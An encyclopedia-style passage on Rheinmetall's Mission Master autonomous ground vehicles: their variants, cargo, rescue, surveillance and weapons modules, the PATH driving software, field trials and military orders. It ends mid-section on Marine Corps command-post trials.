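# Rheinmetall Mission Master: autonomous ground robots for logistics and armed roles

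## The vehicles and the equipment they carry

Rheinmetall Canada, a subsidiary of the German arms manufacturer Rheinmetall, builds uncrewed ground vehicles (UGVs) under the name Mission Master. They are small by military standards, roughly three to four metres long, and each has a flat load deck on which soldiers can mount cargo racks, stretchers, cameras or guns. Rheinmetall offers them for resupply, casualty evacuation, surveillance and fire support.

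In teleoperation, a person steers a UGV over a radio link using its cameras, which stops working when the link drops. In autonomous driving, the operator sets a destination or route and onboard software steers. The Mission Master allows both. According to Canadian Army Today in 2019, the vehicle can find a way around obstacles between programmed waypoints, follow a line that an operator has traced on a digital map, trail soldiers at a fixed distance, or take steering commands by radio. Rheinmetall emphasizes the autonomy, and Defense Daily quoted the company in 2018 as saying, "This is not radio-controlled." EDR Magazine's *Mission Master multiplies its versions*, from late 2018, reports that once the operator has assigned a task, the vehicle needs a link only if the task changes. Rheinmetall calls the kit of sensors, computer and software that does the driving PATH.

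Armed versions carry a remote weapon station, a powered gun mount with cameras that lets an operator aim and fire without being at the gun. On a crewed vehicle the operator usually sits inside, under armour, but the operator of a Mission Master uses a tablet and may be well away from the vehicle. The Mission Master can drive itself, but Rheinmetall says a person orders every shot.

### Origins

The first Mission Master was based on a commercial all-terrain vehicle, which Defense Update identifies as the eight-wheeled Avenger from Argo of Canada. Army Technology names the manufacturer of the Argo platform as Ontario Drive Gear. Rheinmetall Canada replaced the vehicle's petrol engine with an electric drive and, as EDR Magazine reported, hardened only the command and communications equipment to military standards. Customers regarded such vehicles as expendable, so price was important.

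The Mission Master probably began as a redesign, started in late 2017, of an earlier Rheinmetall vehicle. According to Jackson, in *Rheinmetall*, a trade-magazine profile that draws on company staff, development began from scratch around the end of 2017. But Rheinmetall (2017) had already announced a "Multi-Mission Unmanned Ground Vehicle System" for IDEX, the arms fair in Abu Dhabi, and Janes' *Eurosatory 2018* (2018) described the Mission Master as a new version of that vehicle, which was first shown in February 2017. Rheinmetall (2018) launched the Mission Master Cargo at the Eurosatory arms fair in Paris on 11 June 2018. The first production vehicles had reached customers by the end of that year, according to EDR Magazine.

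A larger diesel model, the XT (for "extreme terrain"), followed on 17 June 2021. Its chassis came from another supplier, Zeal Motors. Rheinmetall then renamed the original vehicle SP, for "silent partner", as Army Technology reported. The hybrid CXT, a compact version of the XT concept, appeared in Washington on 10 October 2022, according to Military Periscope's *Mission Master Family of Vehicles*.

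### Battery, diesel and hybrid

The SP has a battery-powered electric motor. It is the hardest of the three to detect because it gives off no exhaust and little heat or noise. It can recharge from many kinds of electricity supply, but recharging takes longer than filling a tank. Rheinmetall estimated in 2018 that the batteries would lose about 40% of their capacity at −30 °C, and it strongly advised customers to use an auxiliary power unit in such weather.

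The XT's diesel engine drives hydraulic pumps, and the pressurised fluid turns motors that move the wheels. This gives the vehicle more range and makes it simpler to maintain. Any ordinary garage can repair the engine, as Jackson notes, and there is no large battery pack to replace. The design also gives the XT a bigger signature, as Rheinmetall's Alain Tremblay conceded to Fiorenza at the launch (*Rheinmetall plans hybrid version of Mission Master UGV*). With the engine off, the XT can still sit silently for about six hours, running its equipment on smaller batteries.

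The CXT combines a diesel engine with an electric motor, so it can cover most of a journey on fuel and the last stretch quietly on its battery. The engine also warms the battery to between 20 and 25 °C through a liquid circuit. A Rheinmetall project manager told Jackson that a CXT left outside overnight at −40 °C will start the next morning. However, the buyer has two power systems to maintain, and the battery is expensive.

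The table compares the first generation of vehicles with the second (the SP2, XT2 and CXT2). The first-generation figures come from Rheinmetall's October 2023 brochure, except for the weight of the CXT, which comes from Jackson. The second-generation figures come from the company's leaflets of August and September 2025.

| | SP | SP2 | XT | XT2 | CXT | CXT2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive | Battery | Battery | Diesel | Diesel | Hybrid | Hybrid |
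| Weight without load | 1,100 kg | 1,300 kg | 2,217 kg | 3,084 kg | 2,200 kg | 2,636 kg |
| Payload on land | 600 kg | 1,000 kg | 1,000 kg | 1,000 kg | 1,000 kg | 1,000 kg |
| Payload afloat | 300 kg | 400 kg | 1,000 kg | 1,000 kg | 1,000 kg | 650 kg |
| Top speed on land | 30 km/h | 40 km/h | 40 km/h | 40 km/h | 40 km/h | 40 km/h |
| Top speed in water | 5 km/h | 5 km/h with propeller | 5 km/h | – | 4 km/h | – |
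| Range or endurance | 8 hours | 50 km | 750 km | 220 km | 450 km (50 km on battery) | 255 km (25 km on battery) |

Nearly all of these numbers are the manufacturer's, and some of them conflict. The figures for the SP's range vary most. In 2018 Tremblay claimed eight hours at 30 km/h with a full load, which would be 240 km, but in 2021 he told Fiorenza 140 to 180 km. Jackson gives eight hours at 10 km/h, or 80 km, and Rheinmetall's October 2024 brochure gives 54 km, which is the safest figure for planning. The same brochure raised the SP's payload on land from 600 to 1,000 kg, although the vehicle itself had gained only 34 kg. Army Technology describes the SP as lighter and faster, at about 750 kg and 40 km/h, and reports that a range extender extends its endurance from eight hours to more than 24.

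The stated ranges of the larger models also fell between the 2023 and 2024 brochures, from 450 to 255 km for the CXT and from 750 to 600 km for the XT, before either had a successor. Yet Rheinmetall still advertises 450 km for the CXT2 and 750 km for the XT2 on its current product page. The XT2 leaflet gives only 220 km, on a tank of about 125 litres. That is 57 litres per 100 km, whereas travelling 750 km on the same tank would require using only 17. Rough ground could account for part of the difference, but Rheinmetall states no test conditions for either range. The 2024 brochure also lists a speed of 70 km/h for the CXT. This may be a mistake, since the same table gives 70 km/h as the towing speed, and both the earlier brochure and the later leaflet list 40 km/h for the vehicle.

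The biggest change in the second generation is how the SP behaves in water. For the SP2, Rheinmetall offers a 3 kW electric propeller that folds away, outriggers to steady the hull, and protection against salt water. The company told Gosselin-Malo (2025), in *Military ground robots now come with amphibious skills*, that in September 2025 a crane lowered one of the new vehicles from a warship into the Atlantic off Portugal, and it made its way to the beach. The company's Étienne Rancourt said the upgrades responded to comments from users in the United States, Norway and Britain, and were mainly meant to improve robustness and stability. Defence Blog's *American Rheinmetall shows next-gen squad systems at Modern Day Marine* describes an American version, the MMSP-H, with the same payloads as the SP2 on land and in water.

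The XT2 and CXT2 are heavier than their predecessors but carry no more payload. Both can now supply 5 kW of electricity to outside equipment and charge another vehicle. The XT2 has studded tyres and 11 cm more ground clearance than the XT had in 2023. Rheinmetall still rates it to carry a tonne while floating, but has cut the CXT2's floating load to 650 kg, according to that vehicle's leaflet. A unit that expects to cross rivers with heavy loads therefore has a reason to choose the XT2 despite its noisier diesel engine.

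### A resupply example

Suppose a unit needs three tonnes of supplies at a position 5 km away. An SP carrying 600 kg would need five round trips of 10 km each, or 50 km in total. At 10 km/h, that takes five hours, within the eight-hour endurance given in the 2023 brochure. The 2024 brochure gives a range of 54 km, which would leave 4 km to spare. In severe cold, a 40% loss would reduce the eight hours to 4.8, too little to finish the job.

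If the SP has to swim part of the route, its payload halves to 300 kg. The job then takes ten trips and at least ten hours. One charge doesn't last that long, so someone has to recharge the vehicle partway through or fit a generator.

A CXT carrying 1,000 kg per trip needs three round trips, or 30 km. With the 50 km battery range in the 2023 figures, it could cover that distance silently. With the later figure of 25 km, the battery would last for two round trips and the third outward leg, and the vehicle would have to return on diesel. A CXT2 limited to 650 kg when afloat would need five trips.

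These calculations leave out loading and unloading time and the slower speed in water. Both would lengthen the job, most of all for the SP, because it carries many small loads.

### Cargo, rescue and surveillance

Rheinmetall supplies each set of equipment, or module, on a sturdy plate that soldiers bolt to the vehicle and plug in. The company says swapping modules takes minutes. Most modules first appeared at arms fairs, where an exhibit shows little more than that the parts fit together, so it matters which ones armies have bought and which have fired live ammunition.

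The cargo version is the simplest and best established. The 2018 version had adjustable storage, a loudspeaker and microphone for talking through the vehicle, and smokescreen launchers. A trailer followed in 2019. Rheinmetall had sold the cargo version to an undisclosed first customer by late 2018, and Britain ordered four in April 2020 (Rovery, 2020).

The Rescue module carries two stretchers, oxygen masks and a defibrillator, which is more equipment than a medic could carry on foot. Rheinmetall launched it at an arms fair in Ottawa in May 2019 (Cranny-Evans, 2019, *Rheinmetall launches Mission Master Rescue model at CANSEC 2019*). US Marines later tried casualty transport in Australia, with a marine playing the wounded soldier. Two or three people lifted the casualty aboard, a medic could ride along on an added seat, and the vehicle kept to 20 km/h or less to spare the patient and give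 its software time to react. Rheinmetall has since shown the British Army a medical module on the CXT, which it developed with the University of Sherbrooke. Janes reports that this vehicle weighs three tonnes in total and has a moveable stretcher and a hot and cold box. These were demonstrations and exercises, and none of the reports mentions a sale of the module itself.

For surveillance, the vehicle raises a telescopic mast with day and infrared cameras, a radar and a laser rangefinder. Rheinmetall was developing this module in 2018 for a customer in the Middle East and displayed it in Ottawa in 2019. The mast's height limits how far its sensors can reach, so later vehicles have also carried the Khronos, a tethered drone from the French company Elistair that hovers above the vehicle on a cable. Military Periscope reports a demonstration of the drone with an SP before European military officials,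 and Defence Industry Europe's *Rheinmetall presents new Mission Master CXT for the first time in Europe* (2024) announced it on a CXT at Eurosatory. The vehicle that swam ashore in Portugal also carried a mast, an Elistair drone and a radar.

### Guns, rockets and loitering munitions

The Armed Reconnaissance version combines surveillance equipment with a light weapon. Overt Defense's *Rheinmetall Mission Master-Armed Reconnaissance UGV Unveiled* lists a 3.5-metre retractable mast with a radar, an infrared camera and a laser that can measure the distance to a target or mark it for guided weapons. The vehicle also carries a 7.62 mm machine gun in a Fieldranger Light, one of Rheinmetall's remote weapon stations. The article covers the unveiling in December 2020 and mentions no firing or buyer.

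The Fire Support module has a much longer record. According to Janes, Rheinmetall tested a 12.7 mm machine gun on the vehicle at a Canadian military base at the end of 2017, before the Mission Master had its name, at ranges of up to 800 m. Buyers can choose that gun, a 40 mm grenade launcher, or the M134D, a 7.62 mm gun with rotating barrels from the American company Dillon Aero. Spartanat reports live firing in Spain with an M134D in a weapon station from the Spanish firm Escribano. In March 2024 Rheinmetall announced another live-fire demonstration, for the US Marine Corps in Ohio. Rheinmetall (2026) now lists the "integration and fielding" of the Fieldranger as a milestone with the Marines, which would mean that a unit has an armed version, though this is the company's own claim. In 2018 Rheinmetall also expected to have a version with anti-tank missiles within a year, but neither the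 2023 nor the 2024 brochure includes it.

The name "Protection" has covered several different vehicles. In 2018 it meant any armed Mission Master. In June 2019 Rheinmetall used it for one with rockets (Rheinmetall, 2019), and by September for one with Warmates, loitering munitions from Poland's WB Group (Rheinmetall, 2019). A loitering munition is a small uncrewed aircraft with a warhead. It circles while its camera searches the ground, then dives into the target once someone has decided to attack. Mönch's *MISSION MASTER Shown With WARMATE Integrated* (2019) describes a launcher for six Warmates, on display at the MSPO arms fair in Poland. Three years later Rheinmetall exhibited an XT with a six-cell launcher for a different munition, UVision's Hero 120 (Fiorenza, *Eurosatory 2022*, 2022). At the Portuguese exercise in 2025 the Hero 120 stood beside a Mission Master, and the munition's crew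 described setting it up on the beach to launch.

The rockets, by contrast, have been live-fired twice. They are 70 mm Thales weapons, originally for aircraft, carried in two seven-tube launchers on a Fieldranger Multi weapon station. Tremblay told Fiorenza (2019, *Rheinmetall Mission Master UGV qualified for firing 70 mm rockets*) that a Mission Master controlled by one soldier fired all 14 in 1.6 seconds on 20 March 2019, at the Overberg range in South Africa. Those rockets were unguided and suited to saturating an area. Rheinmetall (2022) later announced that laser-guided rockets had been fired in Sweden at a 4x4 vehicle 4 km away, with delegations from six countries watching. The company says the rockets have a range of up to 7 km and that the combination is qualified for use on the Mission Master. In its release, it does not say how close to the target they landed.

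The newest weapon is the Skyranger 762, a remote weapon station for shooting down small drones at very short range. Rheinmetall's *DSEI 2025* (2025), a release for the London arms fair of that name, presents it on a CXT2. The station again uses the M134D, with all-weather sensors and a link to Rheinmetall's larger air-defence systems, and one person can operate it. Santos (2025), in *Rheinmetall showcases Mission Master UGV with compact Skyranger*, adds that the radar comes from Teledyne FLIR. The article also mentions a reported test in October 2024 of an air-defence weapon on another Mission Master, while the CXT version was an exhibit.

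Fiorenza (2023), in *DSEI 2023*, reported that an earlier counter-drone vehicle, based on the XT, had a gun that fires 3,000 rounds a minute to a range of 1,200 m and a radar that can detect the smallest drones at up to the same distance. A drone flying at 100 km/h covers that distance in about 43 seconds, during which the radar has to find it, the camera has to pick it up and the operator has to decide whether to shoot.

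## How the PATH system drives the vehicle

All Mission Masters use the same autonomy kit, PATH, whatever module they carry. The kit comes from Provectus Robotics Solutions, a Canadian company that Rheinmetall Canada bought for its skill in combining data from different sensors, according to Jackson. PATH also works on other vehicles, as long as their steering, throttle and brakes accept electronic commands. Rheinmetall says it has demonstrated the kit on more than 40 wheeled and tracked vehicles. In 2022 the British Ministry of Defence ordered it for 11 Polaris MRZR-D4 light all-terrain vehicles, as Savage reports in *UK Polaris vehicles to become optionally manned platforms*.

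### From order to arrival

To send the vehicle somewhere, a soldier selects a point on a handheld tablet's map and sends the order. Rheinmetall's PATH brochure of May 2024 calls this "go-to" navigation. The soldier can also draw an exact route, or mark out a network of roads in advance and let the software find the shortest way along them. The vehicle continually checks its own mechanics, electronics and software, so the soldier only has to check the fuel or battery level before it leaves.

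As the vehicle drives, lidar measures the shape of the surroundings, radar measures distances, and image-recognition software labels objects in the camera images. Because of the XT's size, lidar and radar leave blind spots, so it also has ultrasonic sensors around the hull. The sensor models vary by customer. Tremblay told Jackson that Rheinmetall would choose powerful sensors for dust storms or blowing snow, but that some customers ask for weaker ones because they emit less energy for an enemy to detect.

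The software merges all these readings into one map, which Rheinmetall calls "probabilistically accurate". Rheinmetall does not explain the calculation in its brochure, but the usual method is to divide the ground into small cells and estimate the probability that something blocks each one. A single lidar return from a snowflake barely changes the estimate for its cell, but repeated returns from a boulder raise it close to certainty.

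PATH also builds a three-dimensional model of the ground surface to distinguish obstacles from sloping ground. Several planning algorithms then find the safest path through the passable area, and the computer turns that path into steering, braking and speed commands. It must repeat this cycle throughout the journey because new ground comes into range and people and vehicles move. If the software finds no way forward, the vehicle stops and someone has to take over.

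### What the operator does in each mode

The table lists the main driving modes, based on the 2024 brochure and on Jackson's interviews with company staff.

| Mode | What the person does | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | Steers throughout, watching the cameras | Carries out the commands |
| Follow-me | Picks a soldier or vehicle to follow and sets the distance | Tracks the leader and steers |
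| Convoy | Drives or directs the lead vehicle | Keeps each vehicle behind the one in front |
| Autonomous navigation | Chooses a destination or route, and helps if the vehicle gets stuck | Plans the path and avoids obstacles |
| Record and playback | Takes the vehicle along a route once | Repeats the route on command |
| Return to start | Presses a button | Backtracks to where the vehicle set out |

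An operator can set up a sequence of these in advance, for example to repeat a supply run. Besides the tablet, Rheinmetall offers a one-handed controller, a smartwatch and a link to its own soldier equipment. Military Periscope says PATH also works with the Android Team Awareness Kit, a mapping app for soldiers. Several people can share control of a vehicle, and the software manages the handover between them. The tablet can also control weapons, but this requires further safeguards.

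Following a leader is easier than finding a route, because the leader has already chosen ground that a vehicle or a person can cross. Rheinmetall's vehicles did this in both of the company's main demonstrations in 2023. In Australia they followed a human-driven car along public roads, and in Estonia they drove to the test areas in convoy, which the company says was much faster than teleoperating them.

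Rheinmetall keeps a person in some following vehicles. Its page for civilian customers, *Path autonomous kit*, advertises convoys of logging trucks in which only the first truck needs a fully qualified driver, but a "safety driver" sits behind the wheel of each truck that follows. A Mission Master has no driver's seat, so whoever is leading it or holding the tablet has to notice when something goes wrong.

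### One operator, several vehicles

Rheinmetall calls a team of Mission Masters under one operator a Wolf Pack. The operator would give the team a task, such as watching an area, and the vehicles would share what they detect. One vehicle could send a target's position to another, or its sensors could turn another vehicle's camera or weapon towards the same spot. Defense Update contrasts this with the "wingman" approach of the US and Australian militaries, in which a person closely controls one or two vehicles.

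It is less clear how much of this exists. Mönch's *Wolf Pack Concept Enables Single Operator Control of Multiple UGVs* credits a new Mission Master with making the idea "a reality" and says one person could run the whole pack from anywhere over a mobile phone network, satellite link or military cloud. Defense Update wrote only that the vehicle was a step closer to the concept. The 2024 brochure lists the Wolf Pack as a capability but cites no trial of it. Jackson, writing after the 2023 exercises, lists wider teamwork among the areas Rheinmetall hopes to expand into.

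Rheinmetall uses the term Wolf Pack for a team of vehicles that one person directs and that divides up a surveillance or combat task by itself. The company has shown some parts of this, with vehicles driving in convoy and sharing a map by radio in a mine, but neither case was a full Wolf Pack.

Such a team would also need reliable radio. In February 2026 the European Defence Agency tested armed UGVs from several manufacturers in the snow north of Oslo. FFI, the Norwegian defence research institute that ran the trial, reports in *The European Defence Agency tested unmanned combat vehicles in Norway* that interference disrupted communications during the preparations, even though nobody was jamming them. A single vehicle that loses its link can carry on with its orders, but vehicles in a team can no longer share what they detect, and the operator can no longer redirect them.

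### Navigation without satellite signals

Autonomous vehicles normally use satellite positioning, such as GPS, to locate themselves. An enemy can jam the signals or transmit false ones, and trees also weaken them. When this happens, PATH uses dead reckoning instead.

An inertial measurement unit in the vehicle measures rotation and acceleration. The computer adds up the rotation to get a heading, and adds up the acceleration once to get speed and again to get distance. Errors add up too, so if the measured acceleration is wrong by a constant amount *b*, the position is wrong by ½*bt*² after time *t*. An error of a thousandth of a metre per second squared puts the position off by 1.8 m after one minute and 180 m after ten. Counting wheel turns can limit the distance error, but a one-degree heading error still puts the vehicle about 17 m to the side after a kilometre.

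Tremblay told Jackson that Rheinmetall had chosen an inertial unit good enough for the vehicles to travel "quite long distances" before they drifted noticeably. He gave no figures for the distance or the error, so a buyer would have to measure both.

To correct the drift, PATH uses SLAM, in which the vehicle maps its surroundings and works out its position on the map at the same time. If the software recognises a particular tree, building or rock formation, it can calculate the vehicle's position and reset the inertial estimate. Soldiers can also load a two- or three-dimensional map before the mission, which gives the software landmarks to look for from the start.

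Rheinmetall tested this in a mine, where satellite signals cannot reach. The first vehicle built a detailed lidar map as it drove and sent it to the others over a mesh network, in which each radio can relay messages for the rest. The other vehicles used the map to find their positions while the leader explored further and extended the map. Eric Diniz, a project management specialist at Rheinmetall Canada, described the test to Jackson but gave no figures for accuracy. Mine tunnels also suit lidar, since their walls are solid and don't change from month to month.

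Forests change much more. *One year in a forest* (Boxan, Lauzon and colleagues, 2026) compares nine methods of tracking position and building maps, using 64 km of data from a robot driven through a subarctic Canadian forest over a year. Temperatures varied by more than 60 °C between summer and winter, and over a metre of snow built up in open areas. The complex SLAM methods were only slightly more accurate than a simple baseline that measured the robot's own motion, and they failed more often. Lidar could still locate the robot on a map from another season, but radar and cameras often could not, sometimes even within the same season.

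The robot did not use PATH, so these results do not measure the Mission Master's performance, but they support Rheinmetall's decision to invest in a good inertial unit. They also suggest that an army should be wary of relying on a summer map in winter, particularly if the vehicle has to match its surroundings to the map without lidar.

### Blackout Mode

Lidar sends out laser pulses, which soldiers with suitable goggles can spot. C4ISRNET's *The military robots are coming at some point* (2023) reported that a representative of the French manufacturer Nexter raised this risk at the Estonian trials. Luc Brunet of Rheinmetall Provectus told the same reporter that his company shared this worry and had spent a year testing sensors that emit nothing.

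Rheinmetall's Blackout Mode turns off the lidar's laser. According to Jackson, the vehicle then typically navigates by its inertial system alone. It can also use ordinary or infrared cameras to avoid obstacles and recognise landmarks.

Without lidar, the vehicle cannot directly measure the shape of the ground. Software can estimate distance from camera images, but this is harder in the dark, in fog or against plain snow. If the vehicle uses only the inertial system, it cannot detect a fallen tree or a person on its route. Blackout Mode is therefore safest on a route that the vehicle has recently driven or that a soldier has checked. Radar and radio transmissions could still reveal the vehicle, and Jackson mentions switching off only the lidar.

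### Speed, grass and ditches

The software has more difficulty identifying obstacles at speeds above the 20 km/h used when carrying casualties. Tremblay said that some UGVs can reach 70 km/h, but that computing power and AI could not guarantee that a vehicle would still distinguish a rock from a bush, or a wall from a fence, at that speed.

With an assumed software reaction time of half a second and braking at 4 m/s², the vehicle would stop in about 7 m from 20 km/h, 31 m from 50 km/h and 57 m from 70 km/h. At 70 km/h, the software would have to identify a rock more than 50 m away, where far fewer laser pulses hit it than at close range.

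Tremblay also said that with no casualties aboard, an XT, a CXT or a Polaris could drive itself off-road at up to 50 km/h "without too much difficulty". That is faster than the 40 km/h top speed Rheinmetall itself gives for the XT and CXT.

Tall grass is difficult because lidar pulses bounce off the stalks, so a field that a vehicle could easily cross can look like a wall. But software that ignored grass could miss a stump or a hole hidden in it. The software also has to judge whether the vehicle, including any gun or mast, will fit under overhanging branches. Ditches are hard to detect because the near edge hides the bottom, and from a distance the lidar may register little more than a gap. Tremblay gave a large anti-tank ditch as an example of something the SP could not cross, and said that the lower speed meant it would not have to brake as hard.

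### The European trials of 2018 and 2023

PATH's best result in a scored contest came in September 2018 at the European Land Robot Trial (ELROB) in Belgium. Rheinmetall placed first in the "mule" event, for vehicles that carry loads, according to ELROB's official results. Rheinmetall (2018) reported that teams had 30 minutes to cover a 1,400 m route, and that its vehicle scored 3,151 points against 1,547 for second place and 167 for third. The company said at the time that six teams took part, but in its 2024 brochure it claimed a win over eight other platforms.

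The Estonian Military Academy and the Estonian Defence Forces held their trials with 11 companies at Läsna on 28 and 29 June 2023. The trials were not a competition. Each day the vehicles had three tasks of increasing difficulty, with 20 minutes for each and as little operator help as possible. Teams could load ten waypoints beforehand. According to Army Technology's *First of its kind ground robotics autonomy completed in Estonia*, the terrain included dirt roads, narrow forest paths, fields and woods of varying density, and observers assessed route planning, obstacle avoidance and how well each vehicle worked with its operators.

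Most vehicles did fairly well on open roads but had more trouble in the woods, C4ISRNET reported. Where plants grew more than a metre high, vehicles stopped and turned left and right without finding a way forward, and operators had to drive many of them through by remote control. Rheinmetall's team said its GPS signal was weaker among the trees on both days. Rancourt said the trees acted "as a sort of wall" for the sensors, making it harder to find the best route.

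Rheinmetall (2023) was more positive about the SP, saying it stood out for "limited driver intervention", obstacle avoidance and speed. The company did not say how often its operators had to step in, or how that compared with the other teams.

The organisers' findings would be better evidence, but only general remarks are public. Shephard's *Estonian UGV trial demonstrates work done and work to be done* cites an event official who said the trials had shown a high level of autonomy. Shephard also reported that the organisers had not yet published their report. Markus Otsus of the Estonian Military Academy, speaking about UGVs in general, told C4ISRNET that they needed to be much more robust for a war like the one in Ukraine and that few had spent months in the field.

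An XT took part in the Finnish trials earlier in 2023. Rheinmetall (2023) said that the vehicle crossed icy rivers and climbed slippery banks at −30 °C. That is good evidence about the tyres, hull and engine, but a remote driver could have steered the same course. Diniz told Jackson that Rheinmetall was the only company to accept the challenge of working autonomously there. If so, the trials offer no comparison with another autonomous vehicle. Both accounts come from the company, and without the Finnish organisers' findings, it is hard to say how much of the driving PATH did.

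### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Rheinmetall now makes broader claims for PATH. Its current product page says the kit can avoid moving obstacles in dense terrain and navigate where GPS is poor. In the Janes feature *Germany makes strategic push towards autonomous defence systems*, Zeniewski describes "full autonomous navigation even in the most challenging environments". Neither source supports these claims with test results, and military UGVs still had trouble in woods in recent independent trials.

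The largest of these trials was ELROB in June 2026, when 21 teams went to Thun in Switzerland. In the current mule task, a vehicle follows a person to a destination and then shuttles back and forth by itself, according to *Field trials for the elite of European military robotics*, a page by Fraunhofer FKIE, the German institute that organises the event. Teams have to cope with disrupted GPS, unexpected obstacles and sudden route closures.

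Fraunhofer FKIE's *ELROB 2026* (2026) reports that the judges noted substantial progress, but many vehicles struggled in woods, in narrow passages and around moving obstacles, and no complete system met every requirement. Frank Schneider, who founded ELROB, said AI was not ready for use on the front line. A team from Diehl Defence won the mule event with its Ziesel vehicle. Rheinmetall is not among the listed winners, but the institute's summary does not name all the teams, so it is unclear whether PATH competed.

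Norwegian researchers reached a similar conclusion with their own software on a different vehicle, Milrem's THeMIS. In *Development of off-road autonomy for unmanned ground vehicles*, Thoresen, Baksaas and colleagues (2026) tested it on routes ranging from open fields to forest. The vehicle managed open terrain and wide tracks but struggled in dense vegetation and narrow gaps. One of the main causes was that the software could not classify terrain, the same problem Tremblay described with rocks and bushes. The software's choices were also partly random, so soldiers could not easily predict what the vehicle would do. The researchers judged the software not yet ready for operational use.

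PATH may be better than that software, since Rheinmetall has spent years on it and says it does classify objects. But the similar results from Estonia in 2023 and from Switzerland and Norway in 2026 make it unlikely that any company has fully solved driving through dense woods. Sven Bjerke, a lieutenant colonel at FFI, said after the February trial that the technology was already good enough for transport on fixed roads or routes. He said the difficulty is crossing open country while finding a route and moving fast enough to limit exposure. An army could use a Mission Master on a regular supply track with some confidence, but should keep an operator ready to take over in the woods.

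Operators also still drive some of Rheinmetall's other vehicles remotely. A photograph in *Experimental series ‘Land’* (Cazalet, 2026) shows the company's Ermine 6×6 being driven into position by remote control during German Army trials in 2026. The company is still expanding its autonomy work. In August 2026, *Rheinmetall establishes autonomous systems centre of excellence* (Evertiq, 2026) reported a new centre for this work in Britain.

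### Safety certification

Jackson described ISO 26262 and ASIL-D certification as "end goals" for Rheinmetall's software. ISO 26262 is the international standard for preventing dangerous faults in road vehicle electronics. ASIL-D is its strictest level, for functions whose failure could easily kill someone, such as steering and brakes.

There is no public sign that Rheinmetall has reached them. The May 2024 brochure does not mention ISO 26262, and the current product page refers only to "multiple layers of protection" in each driving mode. PATH probably does not have an ASIL-D certificate, since Rheinmetall would have good reason to advertise one, but the company could hold one without publicising it.

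The brochure claims compliance with two military standards, the American MIL-STD-882 and the British DEF-STAN 00-56. Both require developers to follow a process for identifying hazards, assessing the risks and reducing them. The brochure doesn't name any outside body that checked compliance.

ISO 26262 deals mainly with faults, such as a failed sensor or a computer that sends the wrong brake command. Even full certification would leave open the hardest problem, which is that a vehicle can mistake a rock for a bush when every part is working. Carmakers use a separate standard, ISO 21448, for that kind of error, and neither the brochure nor the product page mentions it.

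## Orders, field trials and the question of Ukraine

Known orders for the Mission Master total 44 vehicles for five countries. Most buyers wanted them for trials, and only the US Marine Corps appears to have given them to ordinary units for an extended period. The total excludes Rheinmetall's undisclosed first customer of 2018 and any other sales the company has not announced.

| Buyer | Vehicles | Date | Purpose |
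|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 4 cargo | Ordered late 2019 | Trials with infantry platoons |
| Britain | 4 fire support | Ordered February 2021 | Trials of armed vehicles |
| Britain | 4 surveillance, 3 cargo | Ordered January 2022 | Trials with infantry platoons |
| Netherlands | 1 | Received November 2020 | Army experiments |
| Norway | 1 XT | Received August 2023 | Logistics trials |
| Japan | 3 SP | Announced April 2024, due January 2025 | Testing in three roles |
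| US Marine Corps | 12 | In the field by September 2026 | Experiments, training and unit exercises |
| US Marine Corps | 12 SP | Announced September 2026 | Further evaluation and experiments |

### Britain, the Netherlands, Norway and Japan

Britain bought its 15 vehicles for the Robotic Platoon Vehicle programme, which tested how much uncrewed vehicles could help a platoon fighting on foot. It ordered the first four at the end of 2019, and Rheinmetall (2020) announced the order in April 2020. The order included training, spare parts and two stretcher systems that soldiers could fit in 60 seconds.

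The next four came with a 7.62 mm machine gun on a Fieldranger Multi weapon station. According to Rheinmetall (2021), Britain wanted them to "explore potential future capabilities", so buying them did not mean the army had decided to use armed robots.

Fiorenza reports in *UK orders seven more Mission Master A-UGVs from Rheinmetall* that the last seven had a tougher drivetrain and a frame that gave mechanics easier access. Rheinmetall also pointed to a diesel generator for long missions and said customer feedback was one of the main reasons for the improvements. This suggests that soldiers had found the earlier vehicles too fragile or too hard to repair. Fifteen vehicles are enough to try out several roles with a few platoons, but far too few to equip a brigade.

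The Dutch army received one vehicle in November 2020 for its concept development and experimentation programme, according to a company text on PresseBox. Norway also bought one, an XT, through its defence research institute, FFI. Rancourt told Fiorenza (2023) that Norway was the first customer for the XT and had chosen it for its mobility and performance in Arctic weather. He added that Norway could later fit surveillance equipment or buy more.

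Of Japan's three SPs, one has a cargo module, one a surveillance module and one a remote weapon station. European Security & Defence (2024) reported that the contract was worth several million dollars and included long-term support, with the Japanese firm Marubeni Aerospace learning to maintain the vehicles locally. With one vehicle of each type, the Japanese army can compare roles but cannot test, say, a resupply convoy.

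### The Marines' first trials

The Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory, which tests new equipment and tactics for the service, began trials of two SPs in early 2023. That summer it took them to Talisman Sabre, a large military exercise in Australia. Shephard's *USMC experiments with Mission Master UGVs in Australia* reported that one was equipped to carry casualties and followed a convoy. A photograph in Alvarado's *CLB 31 Conducts Medical Training During Talisman Sabre 23* (2023) shows marines and sailors riding on a Mission Master during medical training.

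Rheinmetall had supplied the vehicles and sent staff from Australia, Canada and the United States to help test them. The exercise let marines practise with the vehicles, but it is weak evidence that they could have kept them running without that help.

U.S. Marine infantry were using the Mission Master by October 2023. A Marine Corps photograph from California shows a lance corporal of the 3rd Battalion, 4th Marine Regiment, using a radio device to command one. The device can control several uncrewed vehicles at once, but the caption mentions only one.

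In December 2023 the Marines ordered six more SPs for III Marine Expeditionary Force, their main force in Japan. Four were for the same battalion, which was to be the first to train with the vehicles for a deployment and then deploy with them, according to Military Periscope. Rheinmetall now says the Marines have 12 vehicles in the field. That order and the two vehicles from Australia would account for eight, and it is unclear when the Marines acquired the other four.

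### Casualties and command posts in Okinawa

In August 2025, medics of the 4th Marine Regiment practised evacuating casualties on a Mission Master at Camp Schwab in Okinawa. David Long, the senior enlisted sailor at the regiment's aid station, said his medics had never trained with an autonomous vehicle for this before (Dela Torre, 2025, *U.S. Marines and Sailors Train and Experiment with Emerging Drone Technology*). He said the Mission Master spared Marines from carrying a stretcher over a long distance or calling for a large, loud vehicle, and let medics treat the patient on the way.

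Long's comments are useful because he would have to use the vehicle in a war, but he was describing a training session without enemy fire. Dela Torre does not report how far the vehicle travelled, how many casualties it moved or how often a person had to steer it.

A logistics specialist also operated the vehicle at the same camp that October, as a photograph in *U.S. Marines Conduct Mission Master Training* (Mocan, 2025) shows. In another exercise in Japan, marines used it to carry supplies between dispersed groups, according to Defence Blog's *U.S. Marines use robotic ‘mules’ in Japan assault drill*.

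The most specific lesson came from an attempt to make a regiment's command post small enough to move on foot. The post needs radios, satellite links, servers, antennas and generators. Several trucks can carry this equipment, but they need fuel, drivers and guards and are easy to detect. Marines can carry it on their backs instead, but the weight limits what they can bring and how long they can operate.

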